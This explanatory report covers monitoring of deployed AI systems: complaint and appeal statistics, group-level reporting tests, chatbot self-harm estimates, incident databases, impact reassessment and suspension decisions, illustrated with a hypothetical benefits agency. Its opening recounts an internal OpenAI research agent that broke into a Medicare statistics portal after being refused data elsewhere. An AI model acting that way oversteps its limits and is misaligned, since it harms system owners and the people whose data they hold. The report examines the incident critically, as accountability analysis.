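A report can also arrive too late or reach the wrong person. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it turned to the portal, which Services Australia runs, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

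The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
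| 11 September | Services Australia's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which may explain much of the first delay. The second delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI took at least 29 days to send an email about something it had already documented. That is nearly twice the longest deadline the EU's AI Act sets for reporting a serious incident.

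The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia has a 24-hour security centre, but its staff checked this inbox once a day. A phone call to that centre would probably have been faster. An operator that reports an incident should keep trying until a named person confirms they have the report.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. The government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for not reporting incidents quickly. Such a rule could shorten the 29 days, but it would do little about the first 54 days unless companies also had to look for incidents sooner.

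Late reporting also happens outside AI companies. An audit found that Services Australia reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

### Why few complaints don't mean little harm

Services Australia had no complaint to make in July because it seems not to have known about the breach. The number of reports that an operator receives depends on three things:

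reports = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms reported.

Complaints to the hypothetical agency could double because the model became more harmful, because the agency received twice as many applications, or because a newspaper printed the phone number for complaints. A fall is just as ambiguous, since the online complaint form might have stopped working.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters that a harm must pass before it reaches a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved and record it. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the harm has to fit the database's definition. The losses compound from one filter to the next.

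Complaints to the invented agency go through a similar process. A wrongly flagged applicant has to realise that the agency made a mistake, find out how to complain, complete the form and trust the agency enough to send it. If applicants in one group get past each step 80% of the time, 41% of them complain. If applicants in another group get past each step 40% of the time, fewer than 3% complain. The second group could have ten times as many wrongly flagged applicants and still send fewer complaints.

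A survey can show how much harm goes unreported. The invented agency wrongly flags about 3,120 applicants a year. Suppose that four of them report that they went without medicine while their payment was on hold, and that the agency then contacts 200 randomly chosen people from closed cases and 10 say this happened to them. That suggests it happens to about 156 people a year, with a range of roughly 75 to 280 allowing for chance. The agency can learn from the four reports that the harm exists and how it comes about, but they are a very poor guide to how many people it affects.

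### What overturned appeals reveal

Appeals can uncover errors that don't appear in the hypothetical agency's own figures. Each week, investigators conclude that 40 of the 100 flagged applicants committed fraud, and the agency counts those 40 flags as correct. If the investigators are wrong about any of the 40, more than 60 of the flags were wrongful.

Suppose five of the 40 people appeal and reviewers overturn four of those five decisions. Very different situations could produce this 80% overturn rate, so it may be less alarming than it looks.

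| | Few errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong findings | 4 | 32 |
| Appeals against wrong findings | 4 | 4 |
| Appeals against correct findings | 1 | 1 |
| Appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |

When there are few errors, every innocent person appeals and almost nobody else does, but when there are many, only one person in eight appeals, whether innocent or not. If the reviewers are right, the agency knows only that at least four of its 40 findings were wrong.

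The agency could quickly tell the two cases apart by rechecking ten randomly chosen findings that nobody appealed. It would find about eight errors in the bad case and none in the good one. Without such a check, the overturn rate mostly reflects who appeals. People with an adviser may bring stronger cases, and people who are ill or frightened may not appeal even when the error is obvious.

A low overturn rate can also mislead, because reviewers may defer to their colleagues or caseworkers may settle the strongest cases before they become formal appeals. The agency should therefore publish the number of decisions, appeals and early settlements alongside the rate.

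### Combining reports to find a harmed group

Organisations often resolve complaints one at a time and never look for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the financial companies concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analysing the complaints as a group.

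Dai and colleagues' alternative, first proposed in June 2025, is aggregated individual reporting. People report their experiences with a particular system, an organisation combines the reports as they arrive, and certain results lead to action. The organisation could be the provider, which can fix the system but may ignore bad news. It could also be a deployer or an outside group, though an outside group has less information and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

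*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) presents the statistical test behind the idea, which compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who could have reported. At the invented agency, single parents submit 20% of applications but receive 37% of the wrongful flags (22 of 60 each week). If everyone who is wrongly flagged is equally likely to report it, single parents will send about 37% of the reports, or 1.8 times their share of applications.

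Groups may not report equally often, so the test allows for a limited difference. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, and its members send at most b times as many reports per harm as the average, then

relative risk ≥ β / b.

The relative risk is how often the group suffers the harm compared with the whole population. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group suffers the harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

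The test has to work while reports are still arriving. One version uses the betting method described earlier, with a separate pot of money for each group. To test whether single parents send more than 24% of reports, which is 1.2 times their expected share, the invented agency would bet on each new report coming from a single parent. If it tracks ten groups and accepts a 5% chance of ever wrongly flagging any of them, it flags a group when its pot reaches 200 times its starting value, instead of the 20 times needed for a single test.

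If single parents send 37% of the complaints, this takes about 130 complaints with the best size of bet. It would usually take longer in practice, because the test has to estimate that size as complaints arrive. At three complaints a week, the agency would wait about ten months, compared with 11 weeks at 12 complaints a week. Making it easier to complain would therefore speed up the test as well as help the people who complain.

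Dai and colleagues tried three versions of the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the US government's vaccine safety database, and the team divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. Every version identified men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version and on β. With β = 2, the betting version needed 61 reports and would have raised an alarm on 23 March 2021. The team estimates that this might have been faster than the analyses that actually identified the group. But the team already knew to look for myocarditis, which doctors had first noticed in individual patients.

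They also used US mortgage records from 2019, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The refusals were real, but the reports had to be simulated because no reporting system existed. The harm was a refused loan for someone whose debts were low relative to their income. With β = 1.2, the betting version first identified a group after an average of about 400 to 640 reports, depending on who was assumed to complain. On average, the groups it identified actually suffered this harm about 65% to 70% more often. With β = 1.8, it needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports.

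The mortgage results also show how the method can fail. In one simulation, the applicants with the weakest finances complained most. A faster but less rigorous version of the test, with β = 1.6, then flagged groups that suffered the harm only 5% more often than average. These groups did send more than their share of reports, as the test indicated, but most of those reports weren't about the harm the team wanted to find.

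The test can guarantee only that a group is overrepresented among the reports. To conclude that the group suffers more harm, the operator has to assume a limit on how much reporting differs between groups, and the reports alone can't confirm that limit. The operator must also know each group's share of the exposed population. The basic version treats reports as independent, which would be wrong if a campaign group encouraged its members to complain in the same week. If disabled applicants rarely report, the test could miss serious harm to them, even if the operator allows for groups that complain a lot.

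### Harm per use and total harm

The test compares groups with each other, so it can't show whether a system is becoming more harmful for everyone. To find that out, an operator needs to separate changes in harm from changes in exposure. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* does this by starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period.

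Its main case study covers conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It asks in how many of them the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. No source publishes this number, so the paper builds an estimate in three steps:

1. It estimates how many Americans use any chatbot in a given week, from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to such services and the share of its users who live in the US. The result rises from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
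2. It multiplies this by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
3. It multiplies the result by the share of replies that fall short of what OpenAI wants. Based on OpenAI's evaluations, the paper sets this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
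|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

(The paper prints the last change as 3/1.7, which would be an increase. The correct quotient is 1.7/3, or about 0.57.)

A provider needs the rate to judge its safeguards, and a health service needs the total to plan for people who may need help.

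Both results depend heavily on OpenAI's figures. The company published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and the paper applies it to every week of both years and to every company's chatbot. The estimated rise in exposure therefore reflects only the growth in users. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots over those two years, exposure rose faster than estimated.

The 60% for 2024 was assumed, so the calculation can't confirm it. OpenAI tested its models on conversations it chose because they were challenging. The models may do better in ordinary ones, in which case both totals are too high. Some of the paper's figures also had to be derived from graphs and relative changes, and none were available for models older than GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

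Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as ChatGPT did. If a third of the 2025 conversations took place on chatbots whose rate stayed at 60%, the overall rate would be about 42% instead of 33%. The rate would still have fallen, but the estimated total would change to about 5 million. Some companion chatbots are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, so the risk could also have risen for one group even if the average across all chatbots fell.

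The paper reports, with medium confidence, that its result is "mitigating", its term for rising exposure with falling harm per exposure. To test this, it runs a simulation that assumes each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gives "mitigating" a weight of only 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6%, and "escalating", which would mean that harm per conversation had risen, 9.8%. These weights are rough because the error factors are judgements. The simulation draws the errors in harm and exposure independently, although the paper calculated one from the other. If it overestimated the number of users, both estimates would be too high by the same proportion and harm per exposure wouldn't change.

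The invented agency is in a better position because it knows its exposure exactly. It still has to check whether people have become more or less likely to complain, for example by repeating its survey.

### Public incident databases

The same case study also searched two public databases for incidents in which chatbots had contributed to self-harm. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news automatically.

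| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Main source | News articles that contributors submit | Groups of articles from a news platform |
| Who or what selects entries | Human editors | Language models |
| Common counting problem | One entry may cover a single case or hundreds | Articles more than four days apart may become separate incidents |
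| Matches for 2024 | 2 | 8 |
| Matches for 2025 | 12 | 77 |

The researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem from the OECD monitor's 77 matches, which left three individual cases. The AI Incident Database had only 12 matches, but a language model estimated that they described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm, because some entries covered large numbers of people. One of those entries was based on OpenAI's statement about its users.

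All of these figures are far below the estimate of 4 million harmful responses. This is partly because most harmful responses don't lead to an injury or a death that a newspaper would report, and partly because of what journalists cover. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear in either database, even if it harms far more people than a shocking reply from a US chatbot, which is likely to appear in both.

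Using both databases doesn't solve this, because they probably draw on many of the same articles. The AI Incident Database also depends on a small group, with 123 named contributors providing 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

The invented agency could still search them for other benefits systems that went wrong, and add any harm it had overlooked to its register. Finding few cases wouldn't be good evidence that harm is rare, because a family that waited six weeks for its money is unlikely to make the news, and the agency may be the only organisation with a record of what happened.

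## Redoing the impact assessment

After six months, the hypothetical benefits agency has weekly counts of wrongful flags, a file of complaints and a few overturned appeals. Its impact assessment still contains the forecasts that staff wrote before launch. A new director who used it to decide whether to expand the model's use would be relying on those forecasts, even though the agency could now replace them with results.

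### What should reopen the assessment

Some laws require organisations to reassess but leave most of the timing to them, so the agency should decide in advance what will trigger a reassessment. A trigger can be a set date, a change to the system or its surroundings, or a sign that something may have gone wrong.

| Trigger | Example at the invented agency | What to recheck first |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Twelve months have passed since the last full reassessment | Everything |
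| Change: new model | The provider retrains the model | Error rates, overall and by group |
| Change: new data | The application form has a new question about income | Flags that depend on income |
| Change: new users | A contractor's staff take over from experienced caseworkers | Whether anyone still overrules a flag |
| Change: new purpose | A manager uses the scores to order the queue | Who is affected |
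| Change: new law | Applicants may now keep small side earnings | Flags for irregular income |
| Signal: warning level | Wrongful flags reach 70 in 100 | The forecast for wrongful investigations |
| Signal: incident | A family loses its home while its payment is on hold | Severity, and whether the agency can undo the harm |
| Signal: complaints | Single parents send almost twice their share of complaints | Differences between groups |

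The agency needs all three kinds. Reassessing before a planned change goes live can prevent harm, but only if someone tells the right team about the change. The manager who reordered the queue probably didn't think of it as a change to an AI system. Signals can reveal changes that nobody mentioned, though usually only after people have been hurt. The annual date is a backstop for everything else, including harm that grows too slowly to set off an alarm, though it may come almost a year late.

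### Choosing an interval

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the guidance for Canada's pre-launch questionnaire, sets no fixed interval for reviewing the answers. It suggests more frequent reviews if a system handles high volumes, affects many people, works in a fast-changing environment or is in the top two of four impact levels. Departments can also schedule a review after their monitoring reports, so they have new results to consider.

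An interval can also be too short for an operator to learn anything. The invented agency forecast that 2 in 1,000 flagged applicants would suffer serious hardship, which it defines as losing their home while a payment is on hold. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs results from about 4,000 flagged applications, or 40 weeks of flags. If it checked the forecast every quarter using only that quarter's results, it would miss a doubling more than half the time. A yearly reassessment suits this harm. It would be far too slow for wrongful flags, but the agency charts those every week and can reopen the assessment when a chart raises an alarm.

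Canada's government originally had to review its directive on automated decisions every six months, which proved too often. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, explain that the responsible team was likely to be in "review mode" at any point in the year, with one or two reviews under way. This left less time to help departments follow the directive. Amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finalise, and by then the government's use of AI had changed significantly.

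The three were describing their own team's workload, and their proposals were not official policy. They suggested a review at least every two years, with extra ones for urgent problems, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* later adopted a two-year interval. Reviewing a policy takes more consultation than reviewing one system, but a small agency could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the invented agency's provider updates the model every month, the agency's charts raise three false alarms a year, and a full reassessment takes three weeks. If every trigger reopened the whole document, the agency would do 16 reassessments a year, taking 48 weeks.

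The agency can limit how much it redoes by asking whether the existing assessment would now mislead someone who relied on it, which is close to Vought's test for a significant modification. If it wouldn't, staff record their reasons in a few lines. If one forecast would mislead, they redo that forecast. They redo the whole assessment only when the annual reassessment is due, the system is given a new purpose or a serious incident occurs. Several small changes can add up to a large one, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, so the annual reassessment should compare the system with the version that the agency last assessed in full.

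With an annual date, staff may also be tempted to change the year on the old document and sign it again. The agency could use a renewal form on which staff record, for every forecast, what they observed, how many cases they observed and what they now expect. A reader could then check a claim that nothing has changed. If the figures are identical two years in a row, someone has probably copied them, since chance alone would have changed a few. The agency could also let its permission to use the model expire unless the director signs a new assessment. Without an expiry date, a team can keep using the model without ever reassessing it.

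### Starting from the system in use now

Staff begin by writing a new description of what the system does today, rather than copying the one from launch. They can follow ten recent applications from form to payment and note every point at which someone saw or used a score. At the invented agency, they would find that the scores now determine the order of the queue. The launch assessment covered mainly the 5,200 people a year whom the model flags, but the order of the queue affects all 52,000 applicants.

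The agency therefore also needs to redraw its list of affected people. Staff can ask who else loses something when a payment stops or arrives late. These people might include relatives who lend money, landlords who go without rent, and advice centre clients who are turned away because the centre is too busy. Some of them belonged on the list from the start, but the agency didn't think of them.

Next, staff compare each predicted harm with what they observed. This is fairly quick because the harm register already has an indicator for each harm. Staff should also check whether the protections promised at launch still exist. The invented agency may have promised in its assessment that an experienced caseworker would consider every flag, but according to the log, most flags now get 20 seconds of attention.

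In Canada's questionnaire, such promises can lower a system's impact level. The questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and those about protections up to 75. A department that scores at least 80% on protections gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk, or 53% of the maximum, which would put it at Level III, "high impact". With the reduction, it scores 76.5, or 45%, and falls to Level II. Under the directive's 2023 text, a person must make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. If the protections later lapse, the system stays at Level II until the department completes a new assessment.

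Harms that nobody predicted have no line in the register. To find them, staff can sort the year's complaints by register line and read the ones that don't fit any line. Suppose nine of the invented agency's 150 complaints don't fit, and five of the nine come from people whose employers cut their hours after an investigator phoned to check their income. The agency adds a line for this harm and marks its rate as unknown until someone measures it. Staff can also ask caseworkers what they would warn a relative about if the relative were applying.

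Marking a rate as unknown is better than entering a low guess. Canada's guidance instead has departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. For questions about risk, this treats an unknown risk as the lowest possible one, so the score for that question can only stay the same or rise once the department learns the answer. A higher score at reassessment may therefore mean that the department knows more rather than that the system has become more dangerous.

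Staff then re-estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, how many people are exposed, and whether the harm is reversible. Combining these estimates into a single score would lose important information. If the agency rated losing a home as 1,000 times as bad as a one-day delay, preventing 5,000 one-day delays would offset five lost homes on paper, but the families who lost their homes would get nothing from the faster payments. Canada's impact levels at least include reversibility as a separate factor, with effects ranging from typically brief and reversible at Level I to typically permanent at Level IV.

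### Updating a forecast with results

The invented agency's forecast of serious hardship, 2 in 1,000 flagged cases, was a guess. The agency gave it the weight of 1,000 cases, which means that it trusted the guess as much as it would trust results from 1,000 real cases. The first 2,000 flagged cases then produced 9 cases of serious hardship. They took 20 weeks to arrive and about six more to close. To revise the forecast, the agency adds the imaginary cases to the real ones:

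revised rate = (2 + 9) / (1,000 + 2,000) = 11 / 3,000, or about 3.7 per 1,000.

In general,

revised rate = (m × g + x) / (m + n),

where g is the original guess, m is its weight in cases, and x is the number of harms observed in n real cases. This is a simple use of Bayes' theorem, which statisticians call a beta-binomial update.

At 5,200 flags a year, the agency should now expect about 19 people a year to lose their homes, instead of the 10 it forecast. This estimate is still rough, as the same method gives a 95% range of about 1.8 to 6.1 per 1,000 flags, or 10 to 32 people a year. But there is about a 96% probability that the true rate is higher than the launch forecast, so the agency should no longer plan on the old figure.

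The less confident the agency was in its guess, the further the same results would move it.

| Weight of the launch guess | Revised rate per 1,000 flagged cases | People expected to lose their homes each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 cases | 2.4 | 13 |
| 1,000 cases | 3.7 | 19 |
| 250 cases | 4.2 | 22 |
| No weight | 4.5 | 23 |

A weight of 1,000 would be reasonable if the guess came from a trial with about 1,000 applicants, but even 250 might be too high if it came from an hour's discussion. The agency has to write down the weight when it makes the guess. Otherwise, a manager who disliked the results could later claim that the guess deserved a weight of 10,000.

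The formula assumes that the nine cases are a complete count, but complaints alone are unlikely to reveal every case. If there were 18, the revised rate would be 20 in 3,000, or 6.7 per 1,000. The agency should therefore repeat its survey of closed cases before it reassesses.

It should also look at when the nine cases happened. If all of them were among the most recent 1,000 flags, the current rate may be closer to 9 per 1,000 than to 3.7, and the average would not show this sharp deterioration.

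At the next reassessment, the 11 in 3,000 becomes the new starting point. If the provider has replaced the model by then, the agency should give the older evidence less weight. It could halve both numbers, to 5.5 in 1,500. The rate would stay at 3.7 per 1,000, but results from the new model would change it faster.

### Asking the people affected

The agency has to ask people what it is like to lose a home over a misread form, and whether they would have preferred a different protection from the one it chose, because the revised figure doesn't measure either.

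The agency could set up a panel of about 12 people whom the model has flagged, pay them for their time and explain the system to them over several meetings. Members of a standing panel can learn enough to question a forecast, but people in the middle of a crisis are unlikely to join. One-off interviews, held by phone in the evening if necessary, demand less of people. Representative bodies, such as disability organisations and advice centres, see many cases and can criticise the agency without fear for their own payments. However, they have their own priorities and may know little about people who never ask for help.

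These approaches also differ in how likely they are to find rare harms. If a harm affected 2% of flagged applicants, a panel of 12 picked at random would have about a 22% chance of including anyone who had suffered it. With 30 interviews, the chance would be about 45%. An advice centre that helps 300 flagged applicants a year would expect to see about six cases. A panel is therefore a poor way to discover rare harms. It is more useful for judging known ones, for example by considering whether a month without money counts as a "short delay".

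There is little evidence on what participation changes, and the few documented cases are mixed. Amsterdam's Participation Council got some variables removed from the city's welfare model but could not stop the project. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) discusses a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. A front-page article revealed the pilot while the assessment was under way. Young and Kneese think the most important question is how organisations respond to the evidence an assessment produces.

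Critics often call consultation token, meaning that an organisation asks for opinions after it has made the main decision and then acts only on minor suggestions. Amsterdam partly fits this description, because the council had no power over whether the city should build a model.

The scoring in Canada's questionnaire also gives the charge some support. Consultation is worth 10 of the 75 points for protections, so a department that scored zero on consultation and full marks on everything else would still have 65 points, or 87%. That is more than enough to earn the 15% reduction in its risk score.

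*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, argues that public participation in the EU's fundamental rights assessments will need additional funding to be credible. If an agency holds unpaid meetings on weekday mornings, for example, few single parents will attend.

Consultation can still be worthwhile when the people consulted have no power to decide. An applicant who points out a confusing question on the form gives the agency information it can use straight away. The charge of tokenism is stronger when people ask for something the agency would rather not do. The invented agency could send the panel its draft before the director decides, and publish each request with its response and reasons. If after two years it had accepted every request to reword a letter and refused every request to change who gets flagged,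 that record would support the charge.

### The fallback, the reviewer and the signature

The agency also has to estimate what would happen without the model. Vought requires US federal agencies to consider the potential impacts of "using or not using AI" and to compare the expected benefits with existing processes.

The invented agency's fallback is manual selection, which wrongly flags about 80 people a week, compared with 60 for the model. If only wrongly flagged people lose their homes, and each of them faces the same risk under both methods, the expected number of people losing their homes would rise from 19 a year with the model to about 25 without it. The model's result is worse than forecast, but on these assumptions it is still better than manual selection.

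Besides comparing the model with manual selection, the reassessment should cover the most promising option, which is to keep paying people until the investigation is over. It should estimate the hardship under that option too, and the money the agency would lose to fraud.

Someone outside the team should then check the new assessment. In the 2023 text of Canada's directive, every system above the lowest impact level needs a review by at least one qualified expert, and the department must publish the review or a summary. But the department has to do this before the system goes into use, and the requirement to update the assessment later doesn't include a new expert review. A department could therefore have an expert review its predictions without anyone checking the actual results.

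Kim and colleagues developed a more detailed process that outside reviewers can repeat throughout a system's life. It consists of a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for everyone involved, a rubric for judging both the process and its outcomes, and a report template. They tried it on two tools, one that tags business documents at a large company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed six experts.

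Kim and colleagues found early signs that the process is usable and identifies problems specific to each system. They also found that its timing matters and that reviewers need some flexibility. The evidence is limited because they carried out both trials themselves. They also don't claim to have shown that better processes cause better outcomes. The interviews are probably the most useful idea for the invented agency, because a reviewer who reads only the assessment can check the arithmetic but might not find out about the reordered queue.

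Finally, a named person accepts the remaining risk. That person should be more senior when the possible harm is worse. In the 2023 text of Canada's directive, the head of the department approves Level III systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves Level IV systems.

The invented agency's director could sign a plain statement: "I accept that about 19 people a year, and possibly as many as 32, may lose their homes while we withhold their payments." Signing this commits the director to more than signing a paragraph about "residual risk" would. The record should also include the date this acceptance expires, the options the director rejected, and any objections from the reviewer or the panel. Some directors would refuse to sign such a statement, and the agency would then have to change something before renewing the model.

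### How often organisations revise their assessments

Nobody seems to have published a study of how often organisations revise their impact assessments. Canada is one of the better places to look for evidence, because its government departments have to publish their assessments and keep them up to date.

Few impact assessments have been published under the directive. Bitar and colleagues counted five in its first few years, and World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* later counted 22. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 409 systems in the federal government's new AI register. Most of those systems are internal tools, and the directive covers only systems that help make administrative decisions, so the gap between 22 and 409 doesn't prove widespread non-compliance.

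Das and colleagues describe the Canadian assessment as mainly a pre-launch tool. They studied what the register discloses and omits, but didn't measure revisions. They mainly criticize the register for presenting AI as reliable tooling and revealing little about uncertainty or the discretion of the staff who use it. Such entries would be of little help to someone checking whether a forecast had come true.

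The government's Open Government Portal does give dates for individual assessments, including these five.

| Assessment | Released | Record last modified |
|---|---|---|
| ArriveCAN, recognition of proof of vaccination | 27 October 2021 | 21 November 2024 |
| Mental health benefit for veterans | 9 December 2022 | 20 November 2024 |
| Privately sponsored refugee applications | 16 December 2022 | 22 November 2024 |
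| Disability benefit decisions for veterans | 8 January 2024 | 21 November 2024 |
| Remote reporting at the border | 13 November 2024 | 2 February 2026 |

All five records show an update, but the first four were probably changed in a bulk edit of the portal. They come from three different departments and changed within three days of each other, and the record for the blank questionnaire changed in the same week. Only the border system's record changed on a separate date, and even that might reflect a corrected link rather than a new assessment. Because the portal displays only the latest change, the bulk edit could also have hidden a real revision from 2023. The five records are not a representative sample, so they can't provide a revision rate.

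ArriveCAN, an app for travellers entering Canada, is the clearest case of a missed reassessment, though the evidence comes from one person. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness said that the only assessment they knew of came a year and a half after the app was introduced. The witness said the government then released significant updates without redoing the assessment, and that an update in June caused a glitch. The published assessment covers only the recognition of proof of vaccination, so it may have been less late for that feature than for the app as a whole. Redoing the assessment would have required staff to consider who could be hurt if the update went wrong, though it might not have caught a software fault.

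Weak enforcement may be one reason revisions are hard to find. When Bitar and colleagues wrote their review, the Secretariat had never disciplined anyone under the directive. Amendments in June 2025 later strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

Other countries can't fill the gap yet. A US agency that wrote its first assessment for the April 2026 deadline and chose a yearly schedule won't have to repeat it until 2027, and the EU's duty to update fundamental rights assessments doesn't apply until December 2027. Researchers have also given the subject less attention than other parts of risk management. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, left monitoring and review out of their survey of open problems to keep its scope manageable.

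Canada's new Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire begins with a question about the version number of the published assessment, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). This small change could make revisions much easier to count. If departments fill in the number and keep the old versions online, anyone will be able to see which forecasts they changed and which they kept.

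## Deciding whether to continue, correct, restrict or withdraw

A reassessment gives the invented benefits agency better forecasts, but the director still has to decide what to do with the model. The director could keep it, correct a fault, add a human check, stop using it for some applications, or switch it off.

### The range of responses

The table runs from the mildest response to the most severe.

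| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Example at the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | A figure has moved, but chance could explain it, or the harm is small and easy to undo | Recheck 20 closed files a week instead of ten |
| Correct | Staff know the cause and can test a fix | Stop the form from recording a grant as income |
| Add human review | A person could spot the error from the information available, and has time to look | A caseworker reads each flagged application before payment stops |
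| Narrow the use | The harm falls mainly on cases that staff can identify in advance | Select seasonal workers' applications by hand |
| Suspend | Harm reaches the stop level, or it may be severe and nobody yet knows the cause | Select all applications by hand until staff find the cause |
| Withdraw for good | Corrections have failed and the fallback does better, or no error rate would make the use acceptable | End the contract |

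An operator can combine these responses and doesn't have to try the mild ones first. If someone dies after the agency stops their payment, the director shouldn't spend a month monitoring the system more closely before taking stronger action. Closer monitoring also needs an end date and a result that would trigger a stronger response, because otherwise it is hard to distinguish from doing nothing. Adding human review can be just as ineffective. Caseworkers at the invented agency now spend 20 seconds on most flags, so a second caseworker with the same workload would probably catch very little.

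Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has both corrected and restricted its cars. Some of them stopped for a school bus but then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo corrected this with a software update to every affected car, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo had no fix ready for a later problem with flooded roads, so it restricted the cars' use. NHTSA describes the interim remedy as tighter weather limits and updated maps, which all affected cars had by 20 April 2026.

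### When weak evidence is enough

Suppose the hypothetical agency suspects that a recent update flags people in emergency housing, who can lose their place if a payment stops. Checking for the fault would take four weeks, and the director has to decide whether to suspend the model in the meantime.

Let p be the probability that the fault is real, H the harm that suspension would prevent if it is, and B the harm that suspension would cause if it isn't. Suspending does less expected harm when

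p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + H).

If the fault isn't real, four weeks of manual selection would send about 40 more honest people for investigation, so B is 40. If the fault is real and would lead only to another 40 ordinary investigations, H is also 40, and the director should suspend if the fault is more likely than not to be real. But if the fault would make six people lose their homes, and the agency considers each lost home as bad as 60 wrongful investigations, H is 360, and a 10% chance that the fault is real is enough to justify suspending.

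Counting each lost home as 60 investigations is a judgement, and the agency should write that figure down before there is a particular case to argue about. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the figure. If the agency counted each lost home as only 30 investigations, the threshold would rise to about 18%.

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for suspension. If the director suspends the model and the fault turns out not to exist, the agency can switch it back on after four weeks. If the model keeps running and the fault is real, a family may lose its home and never get it back, even if the agency later finds the fault.

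Suspension can hurt people too, and the formula accounts for this through B. If the fallback would send 400 more honest people for investigation in those four weeks, the threshold would be 53%. An operator that suspends a system at the slightest doubt may move the harm to people who appear in no incident report, because nobody blames the AI system for what happens when it is off. The operator can often reduce B by suspending only part of the system's use. Here, the agency could select applications from emergency housing by hand and leave the rest to the model.

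### The invented agency's review

At the agency's annual review, wrongful flags have risen from 60 to 70 a week, the warning level. Manual selection would still produce 80 wrongful flags, so the model has not reached its stop level. But the model now flags 16 disabled applicants a week, on average 13.6 of them wrongfully. Caseworkers would flag eight, 6.4 of them wrongfully.

| Option | Wrongful flags a week, disabled applicants | Wrongful flags a week, everyone else | Total | Frauds found a week |
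|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model for everyone | 13.6 | 56.4 | 70 | 30 |
| Manual selection for everyone | 6.4 | 73.6 | 80 | 20 |
| Manual selection for disabled applicants, model for everyone else | 6.4 | 56.4 | 62.8 | 29.2 |

If the director had to choose between the first two options, the answer would depend on the decision rule.

If a wrongful flag is equally bad for everyone, a rule that minimises total harm favours the model, which wrongly flags ten fewer people a week than manual selection, or 520 fewer a year. But the model wrongly flags 7.2 more disabled applicants a week and 17.2 fewer other people. If a wrongful flag did more than about 2.4 times (17.2 / 7.2) as much harm to a disabled applicant as to anyone else, the same rule would favour manual selection. That could easily be true if disabled applicants wait longer for their money or need it for care.

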